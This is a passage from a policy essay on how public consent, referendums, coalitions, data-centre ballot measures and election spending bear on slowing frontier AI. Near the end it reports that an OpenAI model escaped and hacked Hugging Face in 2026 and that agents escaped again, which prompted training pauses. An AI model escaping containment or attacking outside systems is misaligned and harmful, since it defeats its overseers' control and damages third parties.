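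Public agreement would also be hard to establish in China, whatever percentage is required. The Communist Party does not allow free national elections, and people there may not feel safe telling a pollster that they oppose a government project. If buy-in requires the free agreement of the Chinese public, the Statement's second condition may be impossible to meet for a long time. If it doesn't, a ban meant to last until the public agrees could end without the consent of about a sixth of humanity.

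### What the companies would let the public decide

The leaders of the two best-known AI companies say the public should decide more, but they have different decisions in mind. Amodei said he could accept joint governance by democratic governments, which concerns who supervises powerful AI rather than whether anyone should build it.

Altman and Brockman's November proposal comes closer to that second question because it includes a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a society could refuse superintelligence altogether by setting that limit at zero. But they named no body to set the limit and no deadline for its decision, so society has no formal way to refuse. Either company could fix part of this without waiting for a government. It could sign a contract not to start a training run above a stated size until a named assembly had approved it, and give an outside group the right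 to sue if it broke the contract.

| Method | Is it informed? | Is it binding? | Can it say no? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion poll | Barely, since people answer within minutes | No | Yes, if the pollster offers that answer |
| Act of Congress | Partly, through hearings and advisers | Yes, within the United States | Yes, by passing a law |
| Assembly, then referendum | Assembly members are, voters less so | Yes, if the law makes the vote binding | Yes, for one country |
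| Assembly alone | Yes | No | It can only recommend it |
| Landemore's global consultation | More so at each stage | Through reputation and access to chips | Yes, if the organisers ask |
| UN Global Dialogue | Partly | No | No |
| US–China treaty | By experts and inspectors | Yes | Yes, but only through governments |
| Company statements | Not yet, as there is no procedure | No | Perhaps, if the limit can be zero |

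### Different rules for yes and no

The Irish sequence does best on these tests, and a country could adapt it to superintelligence. Its legislature would first ban training runs above a certain size. An assembly would then spend several months on the conditions for lifting the ban, including who should receive the gains, and voters would accept or reject the result. The ban would stay until they accepted it. People who dislike open-ended bans may prefer the Swiss approach. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since renewed several times. Renewal dates force politicians to look at new evidence, but the ban lapses if parliament fails to act.

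A national vote on building superintelligence would still leave out most of the people at risk. If Americans voted yes, a villager in Azerbaijan would face the danger without having been asked. If they voted no, she would be safer from American companies, though she might wait longer for new medical cures and a Chinese company might build it anyway. So one country's voters can reasonably stop their own companies from building superintelligence, but they can't give permission on behalf of everyone it might kill.

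## How do political coalitions shape AI research?

Voters can stop their country's companies from building superintelligence only if enough of them act together, but those who want to stop it disagree about almost everything else. Anyone trying to unite them has to choose how much to ask for. A narrow coalition makes one demand, such as safety tests before large training runs, and its members still oppose each other on taxes and abortion. A package coalition combines that demand with others, such as protection for workers, cheaper electricity and limits on corporate power.

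### What each kind of coalition gains and loses

A narrow demand can attract more people than a broad one. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 60 percent of the left and 55 percent of the right want safety tests. A demand for tests alone then has 57.5 percent support. Suppose the demand also includes a tax on automation, which 80 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right want. If people back the package only when they like both halves, and their views on the two are unrelated within each party, support falls to 29.5 percent.

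But politicians pay little attention to support that doesn't change votes. If 2 percent of the people who want safety tests would switch candidates over them, that is about 1 percent of the electorate. If 10 percent of the package's supporters would switch because it concerns their jobs, that is almost 3 percent of the electorate. The package's opponents may also care more.

A package can also pass measures that would each fail alone. Suppose there are three groups of equal size: one wants a safety law, one a job-protection law and one a levy on data centres. Each group gains 5 units of benefit from its own measure and loses something from each of the others, so every measure fails by two groups to one in separate votes. The groups can trade votes instead, but the results depend on the size of those losses.

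| Cost of each measure to each other group | All three measures pass | Two groups pass only their own measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Each group gains 3 | The two gain 4 each, the third loses 2 |
| 3 | Each group loses 1 | The two gain 2 each, the third loses 6 |

When the measures do little harm, passing all three leaves every group better off. When they do a lot of harm, two groups can still gain from a trade, but the third loses more than they gain. If every pair makes such a trade, all three measures pass and every group is worse off than if nobody had traded.

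Packages also make it more likely that people will take sides on an issue according to their party. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, warned in 2025 that campaigners who learned to "speak Republican" would start to sound Republican to Democrats. He argued that no majority is permanent, and that a party that returned to power might reverse its rivals' AI policy out of spite. A narrow coalition can also become partisan, but a package that includes a new tax or stronger unions is associated with one party from the start.

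### How California paid for stem cell research

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists derived such cells by destroying embryos a few days old, which many of Bush's supporters considered killing. His administration counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers. Scientists could make new lines with other money, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government paid for, so some laboratories bought duplicate equipment.

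Robert Klein, a California property developer whose son had diabetes, led a campaign to replace the missing money. Proposition 71, which went to California's voters in November 2004, allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, with priority for work that could not get federal funds. Interest would roughly double the cost. The measure also established a state constitutional right to do such research and created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to award the grants.

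The demand was narrow, but people had many reasons to support it. Patient groups hoped for treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. Universities wanted grants, investors wanted a biotechnology industry, and the campaign promised taxpayers new jobs and lower medical bills. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger endorsed the measure, although he and Bush were both Republicans. Opponents' reasons varied just as much. Catholic bishops objected to destroying embryos, fiscal conservatives objected to the debt, and some feminists who supported abortion rights worried about the women who would supply eggs. Supporters spent more than $20 million, and opponents spent less than $1 million.

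The measure passed by 59 percent to 41. It received about 7.0 million votes, while John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, received 6.7 million in the state. Kerry's voters could have passed it alone if they had all supported it, but at least some of its votes came from people who hadn't voted for him.

Lawsuits delayed the bonds until 2007, but the money then changed where research was done. In 2008 the agency awarded $271 million towards new laboratories at twelve institutions, which added their own money and donations. Scientists moved to California, and the state's share of American papers on human embryonic stem cells grew. President Obama lifted Bush's limits in March 2009, when the Californian laboratories were already under construction.

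The coalition also influenced which research the state funded and who received the money. The campaign favoured embryonic cells because Bush had restricted them, not because anyone knew they would produce the best treatments. In 2006 and 2007, researchers in Japan and the United States learned to make similar cells without embryos, and the agency later spent heavily on other approaches. Its board had to include officials from universities that were eligible for its grants, and a 2012 Institute of Medicine review criticised this as a source of conflicts of interest. Only 51 percent of voters approved the agency's request for another $5.5 billion in 2020.

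President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research moved some of that research to other sources of money but did not end it. Withholding public funds would restrain frontier AI even less, since private investors pay for nearly all of it. A coalition that wanted to slow AI would need laws, or control over something developers can't easily replace, such as electricity or chips.

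### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until scientists and the public agree, has drawn the broadest coalition so far around a single narrow demand. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories including Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the actor Stephen Fry; and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

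The signatories could agree because the text doesn't say who would enforce a ban or who would gain from superintelligence if a government lifted the ban. They also gave up little by signing. The White House did not change its position. Transformer notes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" the week before.

Another narrow coalition blocked a proposed law. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to prevent states from enforcing their own AI rules. The news outlet NOTUS reports that the push failed twice because of bipartisan opposition. In July the Senate removed one version from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Members who wanted strict rules on AI could vote with members who simply disliked Washington overruling their states. Blocking a law is easier than writing one, though, because opponents don't have to agree on a replacement.

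### The quarrel between ethics and safety researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, known for their work on the harms of language models, answered that the letter spread hype about imaginary minds. They wanted attention for harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, companies taking data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few firms. But they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated material.

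AI ethics and AI safety researchers differed in their politics as well as their forecasts. Many ethics researchers thought that talk of extinction flattered AI companies by making their products seem almost magical, while many safety researchers thought bias and copyright mattered little compared with human extinction.

Some people urged the two groups to join forces, arguing that the same few companies cause both kinds of harm because they make decisions that affect everyone and answer to almost nobody. On this view, outside audits, legal liability and slower development would help whether AI turned out to be overrated or dangerously capable. Others preferred a looser arrangement, in which each group would campaign honestly for its own cause and help the other where it could.

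The case for joining forces is strong when the goal is to restrain companies, but weaker when the goal is to decide what should replace them. People who fear concentrated power may want developers to publish their models so that outsiders can study and use them, while people who fear engineered pandemics may want a few guarded laboratories to keep the same models secret. A coalition of the two could agree on liability and audits but still break up over whether models should be published.

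*The realpolitik AI*, a 2025 essay, proposes a "political ceasefire" on every issue except the future of democracy in an age of AI. It argues that if AI leads to dictatorship, every other cause will lose anyway, and if it doesn't, people can return to their old quarrels. This reverses the idea that political conflicts must be settled before a powerful technology is built, since people would put most of them aside until they had dealt with AI.

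A ceasefire would leave each of those conflicts where it stands, which would favour whichever side is ahead. It would also be hard to say which issues it covered. The essay calls for modernising the armed forces, strengthening oversight of the government and giving citizens more power, and it warns that doing only some of this will fail. Because these proposals depend on one another, people who disagree about military spending would soon be in conflict again.

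### Workers and the neighbours of data centres

Unions have more immediate reasons to resist AI. Leicht writes that American ports seemed close to automation for about two months in 2024, until the dockworkers' union stopped it. The workers would have borne the losses, and the gains to the wider economy didn't persuade them. He expects AI to create many more such opponents, some of them richer and better connected than dockworkers, and recommends offering them something substantial in advance. But dockworkers have leverage because they can close a port, and an accountant whose employer already has software to do the work has little. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, but their contract does not restrict research.

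Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026, is a clear example of a package coalition. According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), its backers include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. It campaigns for strict safety rules and workers' rights, and against AI billionaires who try to buy elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put the group's cash at nearly $400,000, while the largest group on the other side had $31 million, almost 80 times as much.

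Opponents of data centres have been far more successful. On 3 November 2026, communities voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Voters chose bans or other restrictions in all but one, Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. They worried about water, electricity, noise and land use. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also reports anger over utility bills and pollution, and points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these battles for years.

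Ohio had 21 of the ballot measures on data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that helped ten cities and villages change their charters. All ten measures passed, several with 70 percent of the vote or more. Some communities banned any data centre that uses more than 25 megawatts. Meta planned about 40 times that much power for its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. A frontier developer could not build on that scale in communities with the ban.

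These voters are useful allies for people who want to slow AI, but the alliance may not last long. A developer could build its own power station, recycle its cooling water and choose a site far from any town. That would satisfy many of the neighbours without changing what the company trains there.

### An appeal from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world ever needed them. Landemore describes the statement as a call for an international slowdown, which is more than the signatories requested.

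That wording helped the statement spread. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the danger. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too soft because it said only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed". He replied that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once.

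Mowshowitz also quotes a count of signatures at three companies, which uses LinkedIn to estimate how many people work at each.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic therefore accounted for half of these signatures but only about a fifth of the staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement, so their employees were not defying them by signing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. The signatures are good evidence that many senior people fear the pace of progress, but weaker evidence that employees would resist a company that refused to slow down.

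### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked AI developers to go further than those laws and negotiate a shared, externally verifiable limit on the pace of development (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments would act.

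Fifteen days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case rests mainly on what happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for slower progress and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent every paying customer in the country. They also treat the July statement as an early sign of coordination, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

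They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that safety is too important to leave to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful firms. A supporter of public control over AI could make much the same argument.

Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its defence that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. But American law generally allows competitors to petition the government together. Amodei had seen the problem and asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that the work need not wait for one. The suit therefore gives developers a reason to seek a slowdown through government,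 where other people can influence the terms.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies were less united in their political spending than in their statements. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two networks of super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which had endorsed the employees' statement. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has had considerable support from Anthropic.

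The Leading the Future and Public First networks both tried to avoid being identified with one party by running a separate arm for each. In Florida they helped the same candidate for governor, the Republican Byron Donalds. Leading the Future funded a group that supported him, as WYSU (2026) reported, while Public First praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws.

The largest fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and the networks spent between $21 million and $23 million for and against him, depending on the count. That was more than a quarter of their total for the election cycle. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on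 AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally.

After that, the networks became cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

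Overall win rates are a poor measure of what political spending achieves, because donors can back candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, although crypto supplied $170 million of the $250 million.

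These results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including those who favoured stronger safeguards, and Democrats did well across the country. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. Ruddock points out that voters were also thinking about food and fuel prices and the Trump administration's conduct. If Democrats conclude that opposing data centres wins elections, AI could still become a mark of party identity, as Leicht warned.

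### Better priorities or distorted ones?

Developers have narrow interests, and a coalition can force them to consider harms to other people. A company deciding where to train a model has little reason to care about a pensioner's electricity bill until the pensioner can vote on whether the data centre is built. A coalition whose members have different concerns is also harder to satisfy with a single concession. Cheaper power might satisfy the neighbours of a data centre, but it would not help workers who expect to lose their jobs.

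Political coalitions represent people who are organised, who are not always the people with the most at stake. Residents of an Ohio town can block a data centre, but a villager in Azerbaijan and people not yet born cannot join the campaign. Campaigns also favour harms that voters can notice, so it is easier to campaign on noise from a cooling fan than on the possibility that a model will deceive its testers.

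Money can also distort priorities. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit affiliate in February 2026, and Sledge notes that the company's donations may not be used for elections. Anthropic's support may be sincere, and Public First would have much less influence without it, but a campaign that depends on one developer may hesitate to ask for rules that would hurt that developer, such as a ban on its next model.

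A package of demands therefore seems better suited to disputes over jobs and bills, where the people affected know what they need. Technical safety rules probably do better as a narrow demand, because a negotiator who needs votes for a wage law may trade away a testing requirement that few voters would miss.

### Has any of this changed research?

Political pressure has changed some of what AI companies do. Several states have passed safety laws, and California's requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules make developers disclose more to the public, but they don't determine what their researchers work on.

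The clearest interruptions to research itself came from accidents. After an OpenAI model escaped and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz notes, Altman said the company had at least partly halted its work to deal with the problem. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped again. Public pressure may have made the company more willing to stop, but the escapes were a good reason to stop even without it.

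The votes against data centres could eventually matter more, because developers need somewhere to put their chips. So far, the votes have mainly affected where companies can build. As far as outsiders know, no developer has cancelled or shrunk a training run because of the votes. The executives' agreement of 12 September is just as hard to connect to a change in research. To win damages, the subscribers who sued would probably have to show that the agreement slowed something down.
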